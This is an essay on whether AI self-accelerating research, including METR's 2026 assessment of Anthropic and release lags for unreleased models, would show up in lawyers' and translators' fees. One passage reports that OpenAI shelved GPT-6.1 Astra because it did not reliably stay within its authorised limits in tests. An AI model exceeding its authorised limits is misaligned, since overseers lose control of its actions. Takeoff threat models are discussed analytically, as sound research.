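The tenfold calculation starts when AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues consider the present, when people still do much of it. They ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating if a company got no more chips or staff. They call this self-sustaining acceleration.

Their test multiplies three quantities. The first is r, which they set at 1 because software quality and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The second is the capability a company gains from better software, measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score. Tripling software quality adds about seven points. The third is the extra research effort a company gets from a one-point improvement in its AI. The product exceeds 1 only if one point raises research effort by at least 15%.

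Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said AI had made them four times as productive. Anthropic's models gained 16 points over roughly the same period, which works out to about 9% a point. At 15% a point, the engineers would have become more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues also think the engineers' answer is very likely too high. They conclude that the loop cannot yet sustain itself, though they expect the figure to rise as models take over more of the work. Progress can still speed up before the loop can sustain itself, as METR found at Anthropic, because new chips and staff also contribute.

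The conclusion is sensitive to r. If software improves tenfold a year, the highest estimate in the table, while research effort triples, then r is about 2.1 and the threshold drops to 7%, so the 9% would be enough. But research effort may have grown faster than threefold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Counting that as effort would lower r and raise the threshold.

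Tadepalli's model also allows people to do part of the research. A takeoff then requires AI both to become capable of a growing share of research tasks and to become cheaper to run on the tasks it can already do. If AI only becomes cheaper, people remain the bottleneck, and if it only becomes capable of more tasks, a company has to spread the same amount of AI labor over more of them. Each kind of progress has its own version of r, and both have to exceed 1. The estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency.

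Because all the inputs are uncertain, Tadepalli drew them at random 200,000 times from the ranges in the published evidence. Both conditions held in 49% of the draws. Tadepalli warns against reading this as a 49% chance of a takeoff. The model also omits the chips needed for experiments, which makes a takeoff look easier than it might be. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the draws, and knowing how fast it really improves would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome.

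A return of 1.07 also gives only a very slow explosion. With λ at its maximum of 1 and efficiency growing at Tadepalli's 0.92 a year, the formula implies that the pace would take about 15 years to rise tenfold. Some of the draws that count as an explosion are therefore slow enough that lawyers' fees and translators' wages would have plenty of time to react.

### A loop without customers

None of these models of the software loop requires the AI company to sell anything, because the loop runs on software, research effort and chips the company already has. Cunningham and colleagues make this explicit by splitting AI capability into a narrow kind, which helps improve algorithms, and a broad kind, which adds to economic output. Only the narrow kind appears in their condition for self-sustaining acceleration. They call this split a strong simplification, because an AI that got much better at improving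 algorithms would probably also get better at mathematics and at programming in general. In that case, programmers' fees might change while fees for negotiating contracts did not.

Ord adds, much as Reed does, that AI might stop improving at work whose results a computer cannot check, even if a measure such as efficiency went to infinity. Tom Davidson's 2023 *Takeoff speeds report* separates takeoff from diffusion, as the RAND review does, and calls economic measures lagging indicators of AI capabilities.

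Because chips have to be paid for, Cunningham and colleagues add a second set of loops, in which better AI earns more money, the money buys more chips and data, and these produce better AI. They think this is obviously happening already inside individual companies. The extra loops make self-sustaining acceleration easier to reach, but if AI had no economic effect, the condition would be the same as for software alone. AI companies also spend mostly investors' money rather than revenue, and investors may pay for chips years before customers do.

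If experiments need ever more chips, an AI company could not finish a takeoff with the chips it had. It would need sales, or investors who expect sales, to pay for more. This need for chips would slow a software-only takeoff and also tie it more closely to the outside economy.

For a company with enough chips, faster AI progress could even reduce outside use of its AI. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has enough computing power for running models to support the equivalent of about 20 million top human researchers, give or take a factor of ten, once AI reaches that level. Presumably much of this power now serves paying customers. A company that used all of it for research would have to sell less AI to customers such as law firms and translation agencies just as its own progress was speeding up.

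## Economic theory of what happens to the price of human cognitive work

If an AI company took its chips back for research, the effect on lawyers' fees would depend on who supplies the last hour of legal work that clients want. Economists call that seller the marginal supplier, and its cost sets the market price. A cheap AI can take a large part of a market without lowering fees, as long as a person still has to supply the last hour.

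### Who supplies the last hour

Suppose clients in a town buy 100 hours of legal work a week at $100 an hour. A new model can do 30 of those hours, all routine drafting, for $10 each. The other 70 hours still need a lawyer.

If the lawyers who did the drafting leave the trade, the others have as much work as before and the fee stays at $100. If they all stay, lawyers offering 100 hours compete for 70 hours of work, and the fee has to fall until clients want 100 human hours again. How far it falls depends on the elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which purchases grow when the price drops by 1%. With a constant elasticity e, clients want 70 × (100/P)^e human hours at a fee of P dollars. Setting this equal to 100 gives

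P = 100 × 0.7^(1/e)

The fee falls to $70 if the elasticity is 1, and to about $84 if it is 2. If some of the displaced lawyers leave, it falls less:

| Elasticity of demand | Fee if all stay | Fee if half of the displaced leave | Fee if all of the displaced leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $49 | $68 | $100 |
| 1 | $70 | $82 | $100 |
| 2 | $84 | $91 | $100 |

The same model doing the same 30 hours of work can leave lawyers' hourly fee anywhere between $49 and $100, so a fee of $100 alone does not show whether AI has taken none of the work or almost a third of it. Clients' total bills would reveal more. When the displaced lawyers leave, clients pay $7,000 for human hours and $300 for AI, an average of $73 an hour. A survey of lawyers' hourly rates would show no change, although the average price of an hour's legal work had fallen by 27%.

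Lawyers would take years to leave the profession, so legal fees might dip and then recover. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) compares the arrival of humanlike machines to immigration. If the machines have the same mix of skills as human workers, wages return to their original level once firms have bought enough equipment for both. If the machines are better at some jobs than at others, people in those jobs may earn less, but people as a group must earn more. Translators' fees could therefore fall while average pay rose. Displaced translators would share in the gain only if they could learn the jobs whose pay was rising.

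Once AI can do all 100 hours as well as a lawyer, and there are enough chips for it to do so, the last hour can come from AI and the fee drops towards $10. The exceptions are where clients want a person or the law requires one. If the chips could supply only 30 hours, the last hour would still come from a lawyer. Once the displaced lawyers had left, the AI company could charge nearly $100 for an hour that cost it $10. If it took those chips back for research in the middle of a takeoff, lawyers' fees might even rise, because clients would suddenly want the lawyers who had left.

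Over a longer period, firms can build more machines. In one of Trammell and Korinek's models, firms build machines that replace workers only once wages have risen enough to make the machines profitable. From then on, extra capital no longer raises wages, since another machine does what another worker would have done. Wages rise only if general productivity grows fast enough to offset the improvement in the machines. If equipment earns a third of income and the machines become 30% more productive each year, general productivity has to grow by about 10% a year to keep wages level.

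A firm's switch to AI may not show up in prices. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) assumes that a firm hands a task to a machine when the machine's cost per unit falls to the cost of labor. If machines improve gradually, the switch itself saves nothing because the two costs are equal at that point, and the savings come later as the machine improves. The $10 model in the example would save money immediately because it enters a $100 market all at once. If a developer held a model back for a long time, this jump would be bigger, so prices might not change for a while and then change abruptly.

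### How AI can raise fees

AI can raise the price of human work when a job still requires tasks that AI cannot do. Suppose a contract takes six hours of drafting and four hours of negotiation, and costs $1,000 at $100 an hour. If AI does the drafting for $60, the contract costs $460 at the same hourly rate. Clients then order more contracts, and each one still needs four hours of human negotiation, which can raise the hourly rate.

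Suppose also that all the lawyers stay and can all negotiate. If the elasticity of demand for contracts is 1, the extra orders don't quite keep the lawyers busy, and their fee falls to $85. If it is 2, clients order enough extra contracts to raise the fee to $143. If it is 0.5, the fee falls to $25. Fees rise if the elasticity is above about 1.2. AI does 60% of the old work in every case, so an observer who didn't know the elasticity could not predict whether fees would rise or fall.

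Jones and Tonetti apply the same idea to the whole economy, calling the tasks that limit output "weak links". In their model, doing more of one task does little to make up for a shortage of another, so people who do the remaining tasks can earn more as machines take over the rest. They support this assumption with the history of computers. Computing power has grown enormously since 2000, but computers' share of business income has dropped from about 4.3% to 3.0%. If computers could easily replace other inputs, firms would probably have spent a growing share of their money on them. This is decent evidence about past computers, but an AI that could do most office work might be a much better substitute for people.

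They then ask what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at all cognitive tasks, which they assume make up a third of the economy. Output would rise by less than a fifth, because the other two-thirds would hold it back. By their formula, buyers would pay almost nothing for cognitive tasks, and income from everything else would rise by nearly 80%. Workers therefore benefit from being weak links, but lawyers would stop being weak links if AI did their whole job.

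Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, explain why the rest of the economy might hold AI back. They divide work by whether it must be done in person. Surgery, courtroom advocacy and classroom teaching count as physical work, however much thought they take, while anything a person could do remotely counts as intelligence. When physical work is scarce, each addition of intelligence yields less. Better lesson plans, for example, help a school only until the teacher and the classroom become the limit. Part of their evidence is that people with higher IQs are not proportionately more successful and that extra researchers contribute less and less to science. This evidence is rather indirect because it concerns differences among people.

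In their model, AI pushes workers out of intelligence tasks and into physical ones. The crowding lowers wages, but the extra output raises them. In the baseline simulation, wages first rise and then fall. But if the stock of AI capital doubles every six months, wages rise the whole time and level off only after AI has replaced every worker in the intelligence sector. So the absence of falling wages would not show that people had kept their desk jobs. The model has only one wage because workers move freely between the two kinds of work, so it cannot be used to predict whether lawyers' wages would fall relative to nurses'.

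Kording and Marinescu derive a usable test of whether automation caused a fall in wages. Under their assumptions, automation can lower wages only if the share of workers in intelligence tasks shrinks. If wages fell while that share held steady, this would suggest another cause, such as a recession. A shrinking share doesn't show that automation lowered wages, because the share can also shrink while wages rise.

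Bottlenecks last only until AI can do the tasks that cause them, so a negotiator could charge a high fee only until a model could negotiate. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) expects growth to accelerate only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues are less confident that this will take long. They calculate that growth could become explosive if AI automated only 13% of the tasks in every sector. That figure leaves out bottlenecks, which they accept are important, but they also find that AI could offset the drag if it took over new tasks fast enough.

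Overall growth may be a poor guide to how much income will eventually go to labor. Jones and Tonetti simulate one economy in which machines eventually do every task and another in which people keep 3% of the tasks forever. Labor's share of income eventually falls to zero in the first economy but approaches 100% in the second. Yet when they base the simulations on historical data for American business, growth in the two economies looks the same for the next 75 years. They call their numbers preliminary, and faster machine progress would make growth diverge sooner.

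A rise in fees could therefore have several causes. AI may have made a profession's remaining work more valuable, or clients may be buying more. If wages rise and then fall, they will also pass through the same level twice, once early in the process and once late.

### What people do when they expect AI

Firms and workers can react before AI is able to do the work. If a law firm spends $30,000 training a graduate and then earns $12,000 a year from her work for four years, it comes out $18,000 ahead. But if its partners expect AI to do her job after two of those years, they expect to earn only $24,000, so they don't hire her, even though no client has bought any AI and the firm's hourly rates haven't changed.

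*Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (Chen 2026), a stress test of the economy under rapid AI adoption, distinguishes three ways labor's share of income can fall: layoffs, lower pay and a hiring freeze. Chen thinks the freeze will probably come first and be the hardest to detect, because a job that is never created leads to no unemployment claim. This is plausible, but Chen's model does not establish the order. A hiring freeze at law firms could even raise fees a few years later, if the firms then have too few trained lawyers for the work that AI still can't do.

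Young people can also avoid a trade they think is doomed. Suppose someone must choose between two trades for the next two decades. One pays $100,000 a year throughout. The other has a 30% chance of collapsing before the second decade, after which it would pay $40,000. If the risky trade pays w thousand dollars a year until it collapses, the two are equally attractive when

w + 0.7w + 0.3 × 40 = 200

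This gives a w of about 111, so the risky trade has to pay about 11% more to attract anyone.

*Obsolescence Rents* (Cavounidis, Chai and colleagues, 2024) uses its title phrase for this kind of premium. In the model, wages in a threatened trade rise while fewer people work in it. When the technology arrives, wages drop below their eventual level because too many workers are still stuck in the trade, then recover somewhat as fewer young people enter. If workers could change trades freely, nobody would need compensation for the risk, and pay would not move until the technology came. The premium should therefore be larger in law, which takes years of training, than in freelance work that people can give up in a month.

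Their main historical case is teamsters, the men who drove horse-drawn wagons in American cities. The number of registered motor trucks in the US rose from about 10,000 in 1910 to just over a million in 1920, and during that decade it became clear that trucks would replace horses. The number of teamsters fell from about 422,000 in 1910 to 351,000 in 1920 and 178,000 in 1930. Young men became less likely to enter the trade, while the oldest workers became more likely to. By 1919 teamsters' wages had risen by about 8% relative to those in similar trades, but a year later they had dropped by about 20%.

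So teamsters' relative pay peaked just before it collapsed. Anyone who took the high pay as a sign of strong demand for teamsters would have been badly wrong.

The First World War complicates this case because it came in the middle of it and could have raised demand for haulage. Cavounidis and colleagues point out that rail freight volume was roughly flat in those years, which makes an increase in demand less likely. Their wage data are union rates from five cities, and the 8% rise is only marginally significant.

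In 2013, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne rated occupations by the chance that computers would replace them. From 2005 to 2019, employment grew about 3.5% a year more slowly in an occupation with a 100% rating than in one with a 0% rating, while earnings grew about 0.4% a year faster. The earnings gap was smaller, about 0.2% a year, among occupations whose employment had been growing up to 2013. Many of the high-risk jobs were badly paid, so higher minimum wages may account for some of their faster earnings growth. The employment result is much stronger than the earnings result.

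Both reactions reduce the number of young people in a trade, but they affect pay differently. When firms stop hiring, graduates compete for fewer places and may have to accept lower pay, whereas firms have to offer more when graduates stay away. If both happen at once, pay may hardly move while the trade shrinks and ages. Cavounidis and colleagues suggest that the ages of the people entering an occupation may be a better indicator of workers' beliefs than its wages.

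These effects depend on what people outside the AI companies believe. A model that a company keeps secret does not change anyone's choice of career, but a widely read article predicting the end of accountancy might, even if it is wrong. Expectations could move wages long before a takeoff, but that would show only that people were worried about an occupation's future.

### When AI does the research and people do the rest

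Trammell and Korinek consider what happens to wages if machines do research in every industry, including AI, while people still do most of the production. In their simplest version, output is proportional to the level of technology times the number of workers, so faster research raises output per worker, and the average wage should rise with it. They think labor would probably keep a positive share of income and wages would still depend mainly on how firms produce things. A takeoff in research would therefore, if anything, raise wages.

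The size of the rise depends on the returns to research effort. Trammell and Korinek use an estimate of about one third for the whole economy, far below the estimates for AI software, which are above 1. At one third, automating all research raises the long-run growth rate of technology from a third of the population growth rate to half of it. If the population grows by 1% a year, technology would improve by 0.5% a year instead of 0.33%, a difference too small to notice in a salary survey.

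They also expect a temporary burst of growth as capital pours into research, and the automated researchers might soon invent machines that could also do production work. Wages would then depend on details that theory cannot settle. If the machines were good but imperfect substitutes for people, wages would rise rapidly. If they were perfect substitutes, wages would stagnate, and if scarce land or other resources also limited output, wages would fall towards zero.

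Trammell and Korinek conclude that conventional economic indicators would give little warning of a takeoff that starts in research, so the absence of visible effects cannot rule one out. That seems right if AI stays out of production until the research is well under way. But a company that sells its models while using them for research also automates some production. In the town with 100 hours of legal work, AI would already be doing the drafting, although the fee might still be $100.

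Their conclusion is also about average wages, which could rise while a few occupations did badly. People outside the AI companies who sell research itself, such as market analysts or contract chemists, would compete directly with the automated researchers. If the AI companies sold access to those researchers, these workers' fees could fall while everyone else's pay was still rising.

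## Measurements of acceleration inside AI companies

If AI has begun to speed up its own development, the evidence should appear first in AI companies' internal records, which outsiders rarely see. METR saw some of these records in 2026, when it spent eleven weeks at Anthropic investigating whether the company's progress had accelerated and whether AI was the reason. In November, METR tentatively answered yes to both questions.

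### How METR went about it

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary on an AI news site, they held about fifteen interviews and studied Anthropic's internal test scores, headcount, use of AI, and the computing power it used to train models. Extracts in thezvi's post show that they also saw data on the efficiency of algorithms, spending on AI agents, and how much code the whole company and some of its research teams produced. Two Anthropic researchers who specialise in measuring this kind of acceleration collected data for them and commented on the analysis.

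METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also admits that it could lose access in future if it criticises Anthropic's redactions.

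METR probably wasn't biased towards finding an acceleration. Its team had not expected a substantial one, because new ideas get harder to find and progress depends heavily on growing compute. Other well-informed people had similar expectations. For example, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026.

### Turning test scores into a speed

METR's main estimate comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's best models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

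One unusually good model is not enough to show that the pace has changed. The scores of Anthropic's models up to Claude Opus 4.6 rose by about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview then scored 5.8 points above that trend line, or about five months ahead of it, but Opus 4.7, released soon afterwards, was only about one point above the line. At that stage, Mythos could have been a one-off jump.

Newer models made that explanation less likely. Anthropic's system cards, the safety documents it publishes with its models, put the acceleration at 1.5 or more for Opus 5.5 and at 1.7 for Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes its higher figure to the inclusion of new models that Anthropic had not yet released.

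However, METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the scores. When it included models from all developers, the acceleration dropped to 1.4, meaning that a year would bring about as much progress as 17 months did before. To explain the difference, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later growth, or that other companies may tune their models to the tests more than Anthropic does.

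The tests also consist mostly of well-specified tasks with checkable answers. METR is unsure how far the results extend to less tidy work, so they probably apply more to programming than to advising a client on a divorce. Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make its recent gains look more impressive than they are. On the other hand, Anthropic's models already score near the maximum on many of the tests, which leaves little room to show improvement. METR adds that the index has sometimes understated the growth in models' real-world effects.

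Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

### How much of the speedup is due to AI

METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. This doesn't mean that AI has doubled the pace. If progress is twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, progress without AI would still be 1.2 times as fast as before. AI has then multiplied the pace by 2/1.2, or about 1.7. The same sum for other values gives these multipliers:

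| Overall pace compared with before | AI causes half of the increase | AI causes 80% of the increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3× | 1.13× | 1.23× |
| 2× | 1.33× | 1.67× |
| 3× | 1.50× | 2.14× |

If a takeoff begins when AI by itself has doubled the pace, METR's central estimates fall a little short, and only the top of its range reaches that threshold. Anthropic's threshold is easier to meet in this respect, because automated research need only be a plausible cause of the doubling.

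METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the most obvious explanation other than AI, did not cause the acceleration. Better training methods that people devised without much help from AI could still account for some of it. METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's share has grown since then. Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI mostly speeds up research by assisting people. They said it can't yet contribute very significantly to the most important parts of training on its own, but they described "signs of life" that suggest it soon might.

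In a reply to METR on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page begun in 2024, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist offers a different explanation. In 2024, OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast as before, around the time it introduced reasoning models, which learn to work through a question step by step through large amounts of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). Nobody credited that speedup to AI agents, because the agents of the time weren't good enough. Anthropic's scores didn't speed up until late 2025, also by a factor of about two, and the change is visible even in the public index. Nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's acceleration shouldn't be the same one-off gain from reasoning training, a year later.

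This is a good objection, and it might partly explain why METR's figure drops when it includes other developers. If some of them had already sped up in 2024, the earlier pace would be higher and the later change smaller. The objection fits METR's view of late 2025, but fits less well with its view that AI's contribution has kept growing since.

A one-off gain from a new training method should leave Anthropic's scores rising along a steeper but roughly straight line, whereas a gain from AI doing more of the research should make the line bend upwards as the models improve. METR mentions signs that some growth rates have recently increased further, which would point to AI doing more of the research, but a year of scores from a handful of models is very little data for telling a bend from a straight line.

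The answer also affects how to interpret fee and wage data. If nostalgebraist is right, AI's contribution to its own development may still be small, and unchanged fees during 2026 would not be evidence of how fees behave in a takeoff. If METR is right, 2026 is the first year in which researchers could compare fees with a real acceleration caused mostly by AI.

### What Anthropic did not publish

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information before publication. It removed evidence that included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR says the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgment more than is ideal.

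Thezvi infers that METR was allowed to publish only part of its argument and that a stronger case exists. That may be true, but the redacted evidence might not settle the matter. METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. METR also never learned how Anthropic divides its compute between making models more capable and making them safer, because Anthropic dropped that check partway through.

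Anthropic and METR had earlier disagreed over how the company publicly described its speedup from AI. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic acknowledged a considerable speedup but put it at less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version METR read gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as saying that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring."

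The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates, and it matters only because Anthropic's safety policy uses 2 as a threshold. The public report did warn that the evidence was getting worse. Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic had become less confident in its conclusion because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in its models.

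### What the companies count

The companies also publish other measures of how much research AI does. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic grades pieces of work by how much of the job Claude does, and counts those in which Claude takes the lead while people supervise. Anthropic's own models do the grading, which lets the company rate a great deal of work but also means that Claude is in effect grading its own work.

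This share does not convert directly into a speedup. Suppose that 26% of the work used to take 26% of researchers' time and now takes none, and that the company needs all kinds of research work in fixed proportions. The researchers could then do 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as much research as before. Time spent supervising Claude would lower that figure, and Claude's help with the other 74% would raise it.

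Thezvi quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of this rapid increase, in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and research is plausibly close to full automation by the end of that year. But the last tasks might well be harder to automate than the first quarter of tasks, which would slow the increase.

OpenAI instead reports 5.7 agent workdays for every human workday. The company almost certainly gets less than 6.7 times the useful research its staff could do alone, which is what the ratio would imply if an agent's day were worth as much as a person's. When agents cost little, researchers give them jobs that nobody would have paid a colleague to do, such as testing a setting that probably makes no difference. Such a measure can also count either the hours that agents run or the hours a person would have needed for the same work, and only the second is very useful for estimating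 output.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 the company's engineers each added eight times as much code per day to its software as before. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated what the eightfold figure implies for research. He finds that coding agents alone more than double a researcher's effective output in every standard economic model he tried, assuming the new lines of code are as good and as concise as the old ones. He warns that others at METR disagree.

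Suppose research output is the amount of code raised to the power s, multiplied by the amount of other work raised to the power 1−s, so that s measures how important code is. If the amount of other work stays the same, eight times as much code multiplies output by 8^s, which is 1.7 if s is a quarter, 2 if it is a third and 2.8 if it is a half. If each new line is worth only half as much as an old one, the middle figure falls from 2 to 1.6. The estimate therefore depends heavily on whether AI writes longer code than people do, which can't be determined by counting lines.

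Even a real doubling in each researcher's output need not double the pace of AI progress, since experiments also need chips.

Tom's Hardware reports two more of Anthropic's measures. In a recurring test that asks a model to make training code run faster, Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. That task is very well specified, but Claude's success rate on the hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks also rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76%. The second result is some evidence that the gains extend beyond well-specified problems, although Anthropic is again evaluating its own model.

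Tom's Hardware also notes that the company published these unaudited figures days after filing to go public, when it had an obvious reason to impress investors. But the company also had a reason to understate its acceleration, because admitting to a twofold acceleration would have triggered its own safety threshold. Its public statement on that question in August was on the low side.

### What the staff say

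Anthropic's employees report much larger productivity gains than the benchmarks show. In April 2026 the company said that they felt about four times as productive with Mythos. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that by October, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated they were about twelve times as productive, double what staff had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

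These numbers are hard to interpret. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes the fourfold claim to mean that Anthropic would be equally happy with its current AI or with no AI but technical staff who got four hours of work done in every hour, including in meetings and while thinking. The post calls such a gain very unlikely, and its full title adds that a true fourfold gain would radically shorten the writer's timelines.

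METR treats the October answers as very weak evidence because they came from informal Slack polls that people put little effort into. Individual gains also don't translate directly into company gains, since someone who finishes a task in a twelfth of the time may then wait two days for a training run or for a colleague to decide what to do next.

The two kinds of evidence are hard to reconcile. If staff were twelve times as productive and progress were 1.9 times as fast, each doubling of their productivity would have raised the pace by only about 20%. Either people's work hardly limits AI progress any more, or the employees are overestimating how much AI helps them. Overestimation probably explains more of the gap, because few people answering a quick poll would have had in mind a definition as strict as Redwood's.

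Controlled trials avoid the problem of self-reports but have problems of their own. METR's first trial, with data from February to June 2025, found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers about 20% slower. That result is too old to apply to the models of late 2026. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a larger trial METR began in August 2025, more and more developers refused to take part because they did not want to do any of their work without AI. The people who gained most from AI were probably among them, so the trial would understate AI's benefits. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which changed who signed up, and it could not reliably time people who ran several agents at once. The refusals suggest that developers valued the tools, but they don't show how much faster the tools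 made them.

In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's February Risk Report, which argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR (2026) did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the report relied substantially on evidence the public could not see, including internal tests of AI research skills and internal monitoring for signs of acceleration. In November, after seeing far more of the data, METR found that Anthropic's acceleration was real, if uncertain.

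### Whether it will continue

METR saw no sign that bottlenecks in algorithms, compute or data would stop progress over the next twelve months. This matters because, in the growth models, a shortage of chips for experiments could prevent a software-only takeoff. But METR changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as it received more detailed information, and it is not confident in its current view. Its assessment also covers only Anthropic.

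Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic founder who defended the redactions, wrote in a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat that many of METR's conclusions match his own, and that AI is speeding up the company's research but "it's hard to say exactly how much." He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stood against its safety policy, and five days later the company declared that it had met its threshold.

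## What AI companies keep for internal use and what they sell

METR found part of Anthropic's acceleration in models that outside companies, such as law firms, could not buy. The Indian Express gives their codenames as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July 2026, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. Anthropic had not released any of them when METR published its findings on 5 November.

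The release lag adds to the other delays before a change shows up in a fee survey, and it matters most if the unreleased models are much better at work that clients pay for.

### How long customers wait

GPT-4 is an early example of a long wait before release. OpenAI reported spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and further improvements before releasing it in March 2023 (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026, *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*). Anthropic's four-month delay with Mythos was only partial, because it began a limited release of Mythos Preview in about April 2026.

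OpenAI has also held back newer models. Reuters reported in September 2026 that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. In October, The Next Web reported that OpenAI had published 722 mathematics papers by an unreleased model.

| Model | Ready inside the company | Access for outsiders | Release lag | Stated or likely reason |
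|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | autumn 2022 | March 2023 | about 6 months | safety work and improvements |
| Mythos (Anthropic) | February 2026 | limited in April, wider in June | 2 months, then 4 | hacking ability, perhaps cost |
| Model 2 (Anthropic) | July 2026 | none by 5 November | over 3 months | exploratory version |
| Model 3 (Anthropic) | August or September 2026 | none by 5 November | over 1 month | unknown |
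| Model 4 (Anthropic) | September or October 2026 | none by 5 November | 2 months at most so far | unknown |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (OpenAI) | by September 2026 | none; GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November | over 7 weeks to the next version | strayed beyond its limits in tests |
| Mathematics model (OpenAI) | by September 2026 | none by 6 October | at least a week | unknown |

These cases show no clear trend. The lag was six months for GPT-4 and four for Mythos, but the two models come from different companies, and the lags for the unreleased models could still turn out to be much longer. Anthropic may already have released one of those models. Its *Announcements* page lists Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, four days after METR's report. If they came from Model 3 or Model 4, customers waited at most a little over three months.

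Competition probably keeps most release delays down to months. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists new flagship models from all three big American developers within a ten-day period in November. Dima's *Pariul riscant al Anthropic în plină cursă globală pentru inteligența artificială* (2026) reports that the main American developers are often only a few months apart. A company that waited half a year to release its best model might find a rival already selling something as good.

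Safety is the best-documented cause of delay. It accounts for the delay of GPT-6.1 Astra, at least part of the wait for GPT-4, and probably most of the wait for Mythos, which was unusually good at hacking. Mythos was also expensive, and Todd cites its cost, about five times higher, as evidence that it was a much larger model.

Anthropic's reason for keeping Model 2 internal is less clear. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company as saying that Model 2 is one of the exploratory versions it routinely trains and does not intend to sell. The blogger Mowshowitz suggests other good reasons in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic might have specialised the model for internal tasks, or might worry that it was dangerous or would help rivals go faster. Mowshowitz also thinks the rather low uptake of Fable 5 is a reason to hold such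 a model back.

Permanently withholding a model is not new. METR's list of Anthropic models includes one from 2022, codenamed Unreleased 2022, that the company never released.

A delay in training, unlike a delay in release, postpones a model for the company's researchers as well as its customers, so it doesn't widen the gap between them. HotNews.ro's *Anthropic amână lansarea noilor modele AI pentru măsuri de siguranță suplimentară* reports that Anthropic moved the first stages of training its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 to give safety work time to catch up. Anthropic also plans to wait 14 days before it lets a newly trained model help build later ones. If anything, this would narrow the gap, because the company would start using the model later.

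### How much better the unreleased models are

Model 2 scored only 1.5 points higher on Anthropic's index of test scores than Mythos 5, the strongest model the company had released at the time. Mowshowitz estimates that this is about a month of progress. The gap was much larger on a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, where Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. Mowshowitz guesses that the index understates Model 2 because Anthropic did not try to give it many general skills.

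If that guess is right, Anthropic's customers lost very little when the company kept Model 2 for internal use. A law firm using Model 2 might have drafted its leases only about as well as it did with the models on sale. Flat legal fees in the autumn of 2026 would then need another explanation, such as slow adoption.

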